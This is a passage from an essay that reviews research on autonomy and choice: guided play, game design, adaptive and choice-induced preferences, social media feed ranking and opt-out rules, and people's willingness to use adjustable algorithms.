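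Research on guided play comes closer to that question. *The Theoretical and Methodological Opportunities Afforded by Guided Play With Young Children* defines guided play as learning in which the child takes the initiative and the adult supports rather than directs. *Can guidance during play enhance children's learning and development in educational contexts?* (Skene, O'Farrelly and colleagues, 2022) reviews 39 studies that compared guided play with direct instruction or free play. The table compares its overall averages with those of Alfieri and colleagues, in standard deviations. A positive number means the first group did better.

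| Comparison | What researchers measured | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted discovery against explicit teaching | Mostly learning | −0.38 |
| Assisted discovery against other teaching | Test scores afterwards | 0.28 |
| Assisted discovery against other teaching | Learners' ratings of their motivation, their competence or the task | 1.25 |
| Guided play against free play | Learning and development | 0.68 |
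| Guided play against direct instruction | Learning and development | 0.13 |

The last figure could easily be zero. Guided play did better than direct instruction for early maths (0.24), knowledge of shapes (0.63) and switching between tasks (0.40), but not clearly for vocabulary, self-control or social skills. The maths figure comes from 1,165 children and the shapes figure from only 111. The advantage over free play is probably overestimated, because most studies of it were small, and studies with fewer than 50 children averaged 0.41 compared with 0.08 for larger ones. Skene and colleagues rated 38 of the 39 studies as having a high risk of bias. Children in guided play may also have had more time with an adult.

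Studies of guided play differed widely in how much choice they gave children. In one, children followed pictures that showed them what to build, while in another they could decide whether to play in the sandpit. Maths studies tended to allow less choice, and guided play had its clearest benefits in maths. Limits may help with maths, or guidance may suit maths for some other reason. Skene and colleagues call for experiments that compare guided play that offers little choice with guided play that offers plenty. By their definition, even free play can use toys that an adult picked, so children in all three groups may have been choosing within somebody else's limits.

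Researchers on guided play also rarely measured enjoyment. The high figure of 1.25 in the table combines learners' motivation with how competent they felt and other opinions of the task, so it doesn't measure enjoyment alone. Researchers who gave people small choices within a set task measured both enjoyment and learning, and on average they found a clearer gain in enjoyment.

### Who decides the next step

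A teacher or a program can also let learners decide what to do next. *Clicking some of the silly options* (Hwang, Johnson-Bey and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a game about research ethics. In the older version, the story branched at fixed points, and players had one or two replies to choose from at a time and soon succeeded or failed. In the newer version, players had four to six replies and could switch between topics, while the software assembled the story as they went. The researchers expected players of the newer version to feel more autonomous.

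The newer version's extra options and freer order don't seem to have impressed its players. When asked what they had enjoyed most, 6 of the 22 people who finished it mentioned something related to autonomy, compared with 9 of 28 for the older version. Half of the 22 complained of going round in circles. The game kept returning them to learning goals they had missed until they had covered them all, and their choices had no lasting consequences. The sample is small and skewed, because 47 of the 69 people who signed up for the newer version never completed the study. If the bored players were the ones who dropped out, the complaints understate the problem.

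More control over learning can also motivate people without helping them learn better. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) describes an experiment by Xie and colleagues with a self-directed course in Python programming. Some learners had a lot of choice and information to guide it, others had the choice without the information, and a third group had the information but less choice. Learners with more choice and information were more motivated and engaged, but they did not learn better. Xie and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to the burden of making extra decisions.

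That course is only indirect evidence about AI tutors, which can take over much of the planning. Borchers and colleagues propose asking who can initiate, veto or override each decision, because this can't be determined from a learner's clicks. Suppose one tutor suggests the next exercise and lets the student skip it, while another locks every exercise except the one it chose. If the student always accepts the suggestion, her clicks will be the same with both tutors, but only the first leaves her the final decision. Borchers and colleagues also warn that students who leave planning to a capable system may get less practice at it, and that their progress could look fine until the support is removed. They describe the evidence for this as still accumulating.

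### Feeling free in a game

Self-determination theory predicts that players will enjoy a game more if it makes them feel autonomous. Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski tested this in four studies, reported in *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006). In the first, 89 students earned course credit by playing *Super Mario 64* for 20 minutes. Among students who felt equally competent, those who felt one standard deviation more autonomous enjoyed the game about half a standard deviation more.

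The students could then continue with Mario or switch to another popular game. Feeling competent predicted who stayed with Mario, but feeling autonomous did not improve the prediction. In the fourth study, a survey of 730 members of an online community, feeling autonomous was correlated with enjoying multiplayer games and, more weakly, with planning to keep playing, but not with hours played per week.

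In the third study, 58 students tried up to four games each, and they tended to enjoy a game more if they felt freer in it than in the others they tried. Cheerful people giving high ratings to everything would not explain this. The questionnaire is a harder problem, because one of the statements used to measure autonomy was "I did things in the game because they interested me". Anyone having fun would probably agree with that, so the wording may account for part of the link between autonomy and enjoyment.

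Ryan and colleagues also never changed how much freedom a game offered while keeping the rest the same. In their second study, students felt freer in a highly rated Zelda game than in a poorly rated one based on *A Bug's Life*, but the two games differed in many other ways. In *The motivational pull of video game feedback, rules, and social interaction*, Rogers (2015) did vary what a game emphasised. Flexible rules made players feel more competent, and feeling competent led to enjoyment.

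### Real and apparent branches

Experiments with stories can vary freedom more precisely. A writer who wants every choice to matter has a lot of work to do, because six choices between two options can lead to 2⁶ = 64 different endings. Fendt, Harrison and colleagues, in *Achieving the Illusion of Agency*, tested a cheaper method. They wrote a text adventure about a monster slayer called Stump Junkman, who makes six choices while looking for the king's lost crown, and prepared three versions:

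- **Branching.** Two of the six choices changed what happened next. Players who went to the forest met different obstacles from those who went to the mountains.
- **Feedback only.** Players read a paragraph about the forest or the mountains, then reached the same blocked path either way.
- **Minimal feedback.** The text barely acknowledged the choice. Whichever weapon players picked, they read, "You grab your weapon and head out."

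Players then rated five statements about their influence on the story. Those whose story really branched agreed more with all five than those with minimal feedback. Compared with the feedback-only group, they clearly agreed more only that the story would have been different if they had chosen differently, and they were not clearly keener to play again. Players with feedback only were in much the same position as a spectator whose card the magician has already decided, and they seem to have minded just as little.

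Fendt and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that most of the sense of agency survives without real branches. With about 50 players in each group, they could easily have missed moderate differences, and feedback clearly beat minimal feedback on only one of the five statements. The groups were also poorly matched, with women making up 32 of the 52 players in the branching group but only 7 of the 54 in the feedback-only group. Players had heard that this was a choose-your-own-adventure story, so they had good reason to assume their choices mattered, and they gave their ratings without seeing where the other choices led.

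*Real Story Interaction* reports an experiment that gave 46 players the same story, *Dinner Date*, and varied only what they expected to influence. Some were led to expect influence over the characters and events, and others over how the story turned out. The second group felt more autonomous, absorbed and curious, but didn't enjoy the story more. An experiment this small could miss a modest gain in enjoyment, but if feeling autonomous were the main reason people enjoy games, raising it should have had a more visible effect.

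People can also have real options without feeling free. *Player agency under constraint* (2025) describes a pilot study in which players under pressure converged on the same few dominant strategies, and some felt less agency as a result. An option that looks clearly worse than another adds little for a player trying to survive.

When a language model runs the story, players can attempt almost anything, and even the author doesn't know exactly which actions will have a meaningful effect. *Elsewise* (2026) warns that authors and players may therefore disagree about how much freedom a story gives. One author judged this freedom by picturing a branching plot based on the rules they had written, which players never see.

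### Choosing the game and leaving it

Enjoying designed worlds doesn't show that people want only choices designed by others. Players have usually chosen the game, can quit, and know that somebody designed it. A hospital patient choosing between two dinners may know that somebody set the options, but may not have chosen the situation or be able to leave it. The limits in a game can also create an option, since nobody could play chess if every piece could move anywhere. Players can accept those limits without agreeing to let anyone else make larger decisions for them, such as which career to pursue.

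In *Mandatory Fun*, Mollick and Rothbard assigned over 200 salespeople at a technology company to a game they hadn't chosen or to one of two control conditions, according to a summary by ICOS (2012), a forum for organisational research at the University of Michigan. The game made employees feel better if they consented to it, meaning they went along with it willingly. Those who didn't consent felt worse and, to some extent, performed worse. But the researchers measured consent rather than assigning it, and only among employees who got the game. People who already resented their managers may have been less willing to play, so the lack of consent might not explain all of the difference. In a laboratory follow-up, people were more likely to consent if they saw the game as legitimate and felt they had some agency.

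The video game studies mostly assume that people play voluntarily. Ryan and colleagues assigned the games in three of their studies and surveyed people who had played multiplayer games in the fourth, but they never compared chosen and assigned versions of the same game. In both settings, people who felt more autonomy tended to enjoy the game more, so people can apparently feel free in a game that somebody else picked. Many would still have preferred a different one. After the Mario session, 54 of the 85 students whose decision the researchers recorded switched to the other game.

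None of these researchers compared players who could quit with players who couldn't. Satisfaction ratings come mostly from people who stayed, so a designed world looks more popular than it would if nobody could leave. The researchers also didn't vary whether players knew that a designer had set the limits. The *Dinner Date* experiment changed what players believed about their influence, but all of them knew they were playing an interactive story.

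The freedom hypothesis can easily explain why someone happily follows a designer's rules all evening, as long as she chose the game and can stop playing. The hypothesis would be hard to defend if she were just as content when she could neither choose the game nor stop, and still didn't want those options once she knew she lacked them.

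## How the options on offer shape what people want

A player who can neither choose her game nor stop playing may say that she doesn't want to do either. Even if she means it, her satisfaction is weak evidence that the limits are acceptable, because the limits may have helped produce it. People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, and they may come to like whatever they picked from a limited set.

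### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes concludes that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster built on the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a study of adaptive preferences, which are preferences that formed because the alternatives were out of reach. Wanting something impossible is frustrating, and in Elster's account people relieve the frustration by ceasing to want it, without choosing to or noticing that they have.

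Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can get, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers recommend. Suppose a doctor tells a diner to give up shellfish. If she learns to cook vegetables well and works at enjoying them, she is planning her character, and she can still admit that prawns are delicious. If she finds herself saying that prawns were always overrated, she is doing what the fox did. Elster thought that planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while people like the fox lower their opinion of what they can't.

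Learning can also change what people want. Someone who has lived in both town and country and prefers the country has learned from experience, so she should go on preferring it when her circumstances change. But the fox in the fable, who decides the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, should think better of them once he can.

People can adapt their view of their whole situation, not just of one option they can't have. Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. About 48% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with under 3% of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect very little, not because they were healthier. Some may instead have felt that it wasn't their place to complain.

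People don't always adapt to limits, since reactance can make them want a forbidden thing more. But if people come to approve of new rules once they can't prevent them, as Laurin found, they may complain least about the limits they have the least power to change.

### Who gets to call a preference adaptive

Telling someone that her preference is adaptive can be insulting. The philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) discussed women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veiled and lived in seclusion. They complained about the discomfort and the limits on their movement, but they valued the modesty and standing that veiling brought them. They knew what they were giving up and had struck a bargain under bad conditions. An outsider who attributed their choice to adaptation would miss this reasoning, and banning veils would leave the women with fewer options.

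People also find it hard to rebut the claim that their preferences are merely adapted to their circumstances. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, objects to the way people dismiss disabled people's reports that they are happy with their lives. If a critic treats contentment as a symptom, the person can't defend herself, because saying she is happy only makes her look more adapted. Everyone's tastes also depend partly on what was available. Hardly anyone is upset about being unable to holiday on Jupiter, for example, and we don't usually think they are fooling themselves.

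Some institutions openly try to change preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper about AI systems and changing preferences, gives the examples of civic education and public health campaigns against smoking. Smoking is an easy case because many smokers wish they didn't want to smoke, whereas the women in Delhi had not rejected their preference in that way.

I think Narayan and Barnes have a good case against overriding people's preferences, but it does not make people's contentment good evidence about the limits on their choices. A café owner can serve a regular the lamb she likes and still ask whether she would like fish if he offered it. Adding fish to the menu doesn't override anyone's preferences, although it may cost him money or make the menu harder to read.

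### Liking what one has chosen

A limited menu could also affect how much people like the dishes on it. If ordering lamb makes diners like it more, regulars at a café that serves little else will gradually come to love lamb, and their satisfaction will seem to show that the owner chose well.

The classic evidence that choosing between options changes how much people like them is an experiment by Jack Brehm, who later developed reactance theory. In 1956 he asked women to rate household products such as a toaster and a coffee-maker. Each woman then chose one of two products to keep and rated everything again. On average, the women rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower, especially if they had originally rated the two about equally. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A woman who had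 given up a good toaster could ease that discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good.

Dozens of experiments repeated this result over the next fifty years. Then Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that it could appear even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose half the women would accurately rate the toaster 6 and the coffee-maker 4, and the other half would do the reverse. The first time, they all rate a little carelessly and give both products a 5. Each woman then takes the one she likes better. The second time, they rate more accurately and give the chosen product a 6 and the rejected one a 4. The gap has grown by two points even though no one has changed her mind, because each woman's choice revealed which product she already preferred.

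The same mistake can affect experiments without a second rating. In a 2007 study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds who had rated three stickers equally chose between two of them, A and B. Those who took A then chose between B, which they had just rejected, and C. They picked B only 37% of the time, while children who had been given A without choosing picked B 53% of the time. Fixed tastes could explain the lower figure even if rejecting B did not put children off it. A child with fixed tastes who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and B ranks above C only in the first. If the three rankings are equally likely, we should expect these children to pick B about 33% of the time.

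Chen and Risen tested their argument by varying when people made a choice. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice. All of them chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half before the second ranking and half after it. For students who chose before it, the gap between the two prints shifted by an average of 2.20 places in favour of the chosen one. For students who chose after it, the gap shifted by 1.75 places in favour of the print they went on to choose, although the choice can't have affected rankings they had already made. The difference between the groups could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 100 people made a single choice and knew they would receive the print. The shift was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. This difference was of borderline statistical significance, so choosing may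 have had a real effect.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof. With fixed tastes, the gap can shrink, although it does grow if the two first ratings are equal, as in the toaster example. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that Brehm's design is flawed, but argue that experiments found a growing gap so consistently that a real effect was probably behind it. This seems too generous, since Chen and Risen found a growing gap among people who hadn't chosen yet.

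### What remains after the correction

Researchers can avoid the flaw by comparing people who choose before the second rating with people who choose after it, as Chen and Risen did. They can also control which item people choose, for example by pairing it with something much worse so that nearly everybody picks it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with corrected designs and 2,191 people. On average, choosing changed preferences by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained the result. The studies were small, averaging about 51 people, but together they are good evidence that the effect didn't come entirely from Brehm's flawed design.

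A larger experiment with money, reported in *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), found no sign that choosing an option makes people more likely to choose it again. People first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse, which let the experimenters decide who would choose the target and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery. They did this for eight targets, and one of their choices determined their pay. Among the 586 people in the analysis, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. Many people strongly favoured the target in four of the pairs, which left little room for change, but in the four closer pairs the two groups still picked the target at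 similar rates, 60% and 58%.

The two results may be compatible. The first choice in the lottery experiment was so easy that people had nothing to regret and learned nothing about their tastes from it. The lotteries also came with exact odds and prizes, whereas someone rating a painting has to work out how much she likes it. Kanwal and Tran conclude from earlier research that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. A diner who has eaten lamb for thirty years probably won't like it more because she ordered it today, but someone new to a cuisine might like a dish more after choosing it.

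### Choices that people never made

If people like something more because they believe they chose it, they should do so even when that belief is false. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations. They then told participants that two destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. In fact, only nonsense symbols appeared. Afterwards the screen showed two destinations and marked the one each person had supposedly chosen. People's ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose, but by at most about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. When a computer openly made the choice for two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, ratings didn't clearly change.

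*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports a much larger effect. Forty participants chose between pairs of faces and explained their choices, but the researchers secretly swapped some of the faces. Participants later chose between the same pairs with no swaps. The table shows how often they stuck with the face they first picked.

| What happened after the first choice | Picked the same face again |
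|---|---|
| They received the face they had chosen | 93.3% |
| They received the other face and noticed | 82.5% |
| They received the other face and didn't notice | 43.8% |

When people didn't notice the swap, they usually went on to choose the face they had first rejected. Spending longer looking at that face doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, the researchers openly handed people the rejected face to look at for ten seconds, and they returned to their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap.

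Similar methods can change political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people mark on a tablet how far they agreed with various policies. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer but corrected only about half of the altered ones. When they rated the policies again a few minutes later and about a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give reasons for their supposed views. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 232 people.

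The magician's choice had no such effect in the holiday experiment by Pailhès and colleagues. People who saw the trick rated Paris at 67.9 out of 100, while those who knew they would get it rated it at 71.6, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Given the spread of the ratings, the trick might have raised liking by about six points, but probably not by the nine or so that an effect of 0.40 standard deviations would imply. People who felt more strongly that they had chosen Paris did like it more, but this link weakened and became statistically unclear when the researchers excluded people who had touched Paris both times and probably wanted it from the start.

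Pailhès and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the one with faces. The people looking at faces believed they had stated a preference, whereas the people in the holiday experiment had only touched slips of paper. The people looking at faces also had to justify their supposed choice. The political experiments support the second explanation, since giving reasons made the shift larger. But reasons can't be essential, because the people who pressed buttons for invisible destinations didn't give any. They did think they were indicating a preference, so perhaps people work out what they like partly from what they believe they chose, which psychologists call self-perception.

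This whole area of research warrants some caution. In another classic dissonance experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and those who feel free to refuse are supposed to move towards the view they defended. A large replication led by David Vaidis did not find this effect. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalyses the data and reports that attitude change did depend on how much choice people said they had. But the experimenters didn't assign people's sense of choice, and people who already half agreed with their essay may have felt freer while writing it.

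### Telling endorsement from adaptation

Suppose the regulars at a café say they are happy with its six dishes. The owner could test this by serving them thirty dishes for a month and then letting them go back to the six. He could also tell them how he chose the six, or ask them again after they had spent a few months eating elsewhere. Researchers have tried versions of all these tests, but mostly for other purposes.

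A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 closed some stations for two days and forced many commuters to try new routes. Most went back to their old route afterwards, but Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) estimated that about 5% did not. Lasting switches were more common where the Tube map most distorts real distances, which suggests that the way someone else had drawn the map had kept some people on worse routes.

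A month may be too short for people to get used to new options, however. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied Americans who had moved between states where different grocery brands were popular. About 60% of the gap between their old and new states' buying habits closed soon after the move, but the rest took decades to close. A migrant who still buys her childhood brand may prefer it after comparing it with the others, or may just be used to it.

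A decision to stay in a community, or return to it, is strong evidence that someone endorses its way of life only if leaving would have been easy. Many Amish communities give teenagers some extra freedom before they decide whether to join the church, and a large majority join. But someone who leaves may have only eight years of schooling and few friends outside the community, so the high rate of joining is weaker evidence that they endorse Amish life.

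The most direct test is to tell people how their options or choices came about, but this has rarely been done well. In the experiment with faces, people who noticed a swap mostly went back to their original choice, which suggests that the new preference depended on the false belief. But the researchers didn't control who noticed, and people with stronger preferences may have been more likely to notice. A better experiment would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the swap before they chose again. The studies of disclosed defaults did assign the information at random, but what people learned gave them little reason to object.

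Even a clear explanation of how options were chosen may not undo the preferences people have already formed. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students false scores on a test of whether they could recognise real suicide notes. After learning that the scores were fake, students who had been given high scores still rated their ability higher than students who had been given low scores did. Similarly, if a café's regulars still like the six dishes on its menu after hearing that the owner chose them for profit, that preference may have persisted from before they knew.

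Studies of whether these changes in preference last have had mixed results. The shift in political opinions lasted a week, but Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by Taya and colleagues in which false feedback about faces had no effect after a week. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012) reports that hypothetical choices between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later. A preference that choosing helped to create can therefore last for years, so its persistence doesn't by itself show that the person endorses it. These participants had also spent time away from an experiment, not from a restricted set of options. A café regular who spends three months in a town with only one café hasn't had a chance to find out what else she likes.

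An experiment could combine the tests by randomly giving people one of two equally good small menus for several months, then offering everyone both. If each group preferred the dishes it had been given, the menus must have shaped their tastes. The experimenters could then explain how they had assigned the menus, let people eat freely for a while, and ask again which dishes they prefer. They should also ask what people think of the limits. A woman may love lamb because her café served nothing else, and be glad she does, but still think the owner should have let her try the fish.

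## What users of feeds, recommenders and AI assistants do with control

A social media feed selects different posts for each user and adjusts the selection according to what she picks. She can also influence it by following accounts, hiding posts or switching off personalisation. Few people seem to switch off personalisation, but it is hard to tell whether the rest don't care, don't know they can, or gave up looking for the setting. Some people ask AI assistants to make decisions for them, including very personal ones.

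### How a feed picks its posts

A large platform has far more posts than anyone could read. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes how recommenders reduce them to a short ranked list, or slate. A typical feed takes four steps:

1. The software collects candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts similar to ones she has liked. The platform's moderation removes posts that break its rules.
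2. It predicts how likely she is to like, share or answer each post, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts.
3. It combines these predictions into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores first.
4. It records what she does next and uses this to improve its predictions. As The Indian Express' *Australia may let users switch off algorithmic feeds* explains, even pausing on a post or skipping it counts.

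In 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its feed. The software picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts and scored each one like this:

score = the sum, over every kind of response, of its points × its predicted probability

A like was worth 0.5 points and a reply 13.5. If a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.001 = 0.11, counting only those two responses. If she has a 5% chance of liking a provocative political post and a 2% chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.30 and appears first, although she is four times as likely to like the photo.

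The table shows where users can usually intervene, though not every platform offers all of these controls.

| Step | What the user can do | What the platform still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting candidates | Follow, mute or block accounts | Which posts from strangers can appear |
| Predicting responses | Mark posts as uninteresting, or turn off profiling | What to infer from her behaviour |
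| Ranking | Ask for the newest posts first | How many points a reply is worth |
| Learning | Clear her history, or avoid clicking | Which actions count as evidence |

Users often can't tell which control they need. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommended a video. For 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented, TikTok said the user had commented on similar videos. A user who believed this might stop commenting and see no change in their recommendations.

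Some networks let users replace the whole process that chooses which posts they see. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed that others can add to their app. Paper Skygest, for example, shows a user posts about academic papers from accounts she follows, newest first. When she opens it, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's software, which returns a list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports that Bluesky places no limits on what that list contains. Someone else still designs the options she sees, but she chose that designer and can easily switch to another.

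An AI assistant may return a single answer instead of a list, so the user doesn't see what it left out. She can ask for alternatives, but only if it occurs to her that there might be some. If the assistant can also act, for instance by booking a hotel, her last chance to intervene may be when it asks for her approval.

### Replacing the ranked feed

Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram than people who kept the ranked feed, and their political attitudes hardly changed.

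People might leave a feed sooner because it bores them, or because it no longer keeps them scrolling longer than they intended. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thinks chronological feeds are worse. According to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, he told Australian journalists in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch off recommendations, and that satisfaction also drops sharply. One reason he gave is that companies and publishers post so often that they crowd out posts from friends.

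Mosseri has also described Instagram's tests of a feed limited to accounts people follow. Social Media Today quotes him as saying that some people were happy with it and many forgot they were using it, but that on average people used Instagram less and became less satisfied over time. Their friends then received fewer likes and messages, and they used Instagram less too. Instagram earns money from the time people spend on it, so it has a reason to favour ranking. The Next Web also points out that Mosseri gave no figures for regret or well-being, but the drop in satisfaction he reported is harder to dismiss than the drop in use.

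These experiments measure how much people like a chronological feed, not how much they value being able to choose one. Because researchers assign the feeds, people who get a chronological feed have no more freedom than people who get a ranked one. To measure the value of choosing, a platform could ask people which feed they prefer, give everyone the feed they prefer, and tell only half of them that their answer decided which feed they got. If the results hypothesis is correct, both halves should be equally satisfied.

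Ranking doesn't always give people what they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that users did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. A system that ranks posts by predicted replies will promote posts that make people angry enough to answer, even if they would rather not have seen them.

Switching off a ranked feed may not undo its effects. In an experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and more conservative on some political questions. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following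 after the ranking stopped. Earlier recommendations may therefore have shaped even the list of accounts a user chose to follow.

Researchers have tested feeds that users pick for themselves less rigorously. *Paper Skygest*, a feed of academic papers, gained users by word of mouth, so some people do want a feed like this. But academics who go looking for one are unusual, so we can't infer much from them about how Instagram users would respond if offered a hundred feeds.

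### Why few people opt out

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests). The European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) explains that the rule covers platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. A chronological feed would comply, as would one that showed everybody the most popular videos.

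The Next Web calls the use of this option modest but gives no figure, and the audits that the law requires are not designed to provide one. Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors relied on methods from financial auditing. These methods check that a control exists and works as documented, so an option can pass even if hardly anyone finds it.

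There is good evidence that choosing a feed without profiling is inconvenient. In *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected that Facebook and Instagram users could open such a feed but couldn't make it their default, so they had to select it again and again. Bits of Freedom won its court case against Meta and the appeal, according to EU DisinfoLab's *David vs Goliath in the DSA era*. Another group, EDRi (2026), has since complained about YouTube's version of the option.

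Whether people use controls also depends on whether they know about them. The German research institute WIK surveyed 3,252 people aged 16 to 90 for *Verbrauchererfahrungen mit DSA-relevanten Einstellungen und dem Umgang mit problematischen Inhalten*. Some didn't know that certain settings existed, and many started to change their settings but gave up before finishing.

Indifference is harder to measure. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), which draws on documents from American lawsuits, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. They may not have wanted a break, or they may never have found the feature.

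Many people refuse personalisation when asked directly. According to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *Vast majority of EU internet users protected their data in 2025*, 58.8% of EU internet users said they had refused to let companies use their personal data for advertising. Websites usually ask in a pop-up, so people don't have to look for the setting. But users lose very little by refusing personalised adverts, while refusing a personalised feed may leave them with a duller one.

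Opinion polls are limited because respondents judge a change without having to live with it. In 2024 the campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned YouGov to survey 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland about a proposal to stop profiling by default and base feeds on what users decide they want to see. Of those asked, 61% were in favour and 9% were against, but the wording probably encouraged support.

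Australia may soon provide a better test. In September 2026 its government proposed requiring platforms to ask users whether they want recommendations in their default feed, as Khaleej Times' *Australia proposes to let users switch off social media algorithms* (2026) reports. Parliament passed online safety laws with an algorithm feature in November, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). If most Australians choose recommendations when clearly asked to choose, ignorance of the alternative and the inconvenience of switching will no longer explain why people keep them.

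Low use wouldn't refute the freedom hypothesis, which predicts that people can value an option they never take. Someone who is happy with her ranked feed might still object if Instagram removed the alternative. Platforms' usage figures don't measure how many people want the option to exist.

### A little power over an algorithm

People often refuse to rely on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal version 2018) tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use one. In the first experiment, 288 people forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model could make the forecasts for them, but the experimenters warned them that its forecasts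 were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

Participants chose between using a model's forecasts and using only their own. Among those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 points, and 73% among those who could completely overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

In a second experiment, about 70% of people chose the model whether they could adjust it by 10 points, 5 points or only 2, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust it at all. The results hypothesis could explain the preference for an adjustable model if people expected to correct its worst mistakes. But even if every 2-point change were in the right direction, a model that misses by 17.5 points would still miss by at least 15.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control but didn't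 much care how much. People may also not have worked out how little 2 points could achieve.

This fits the experience hypothesis well, since a token adjustment may be enough to make a forecast feel like one's own. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, and their satisfaction was about the same whether or not their changes were limited. The freedom hypothesis fits less well. Participants could always have kept full control by making their own forecasts, but most gave that up for a more accurate model and a small say in the result. However, they knew they were giving up control, and only for 20 forecasts about strangers.

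In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could change them, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

### Feed settings that do nothing

If token control is enough to satisfy people, fake control might be too. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The illusion of control* (2018) by adding a slider to a Twitter feed. The slider supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were, but it actually shuffled them at random. People with the slider were about 1 point more satisfied on a 7-point scale than people without one.

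A larger experiment found that control settings had almost no effect on satisfaction. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, had 762 Americans browse a feed of tweets for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, others had a working slider or a fake one, and others had a button that swapped the first two threads. In the most favourable comparison, people with the working slider were an estimated 0.13 points more satisfied, on the same scale, than people who saw a shuffled feed without one.

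Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have been useful by accident. In the 2018 experiment, people saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave them new ones to read. In the new experiment, people could keep scrolling to see more posts.

Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, whether or not the slider worked. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one. In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users looking at their own feeds, people who didn't use the slider felt more in control than people without one, but still weren't more satisfied.

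The freedom hypothesis doesn't require people to enjoy options they don't take, so it could still be true even though the slider didn't benefit people who ignored it. Nobody asked whether they would have minded losing it. The experience hypothesis correctly predicts that a fake slider would please people as much as a real one, but neither pleased them much, so the experiment may mainly show that people don't care much about sorting a minute's worth of tweets. Nobody tested whether participants would rate the feed differently after being told that the slider was fake.

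### Handing decisions to an assistant

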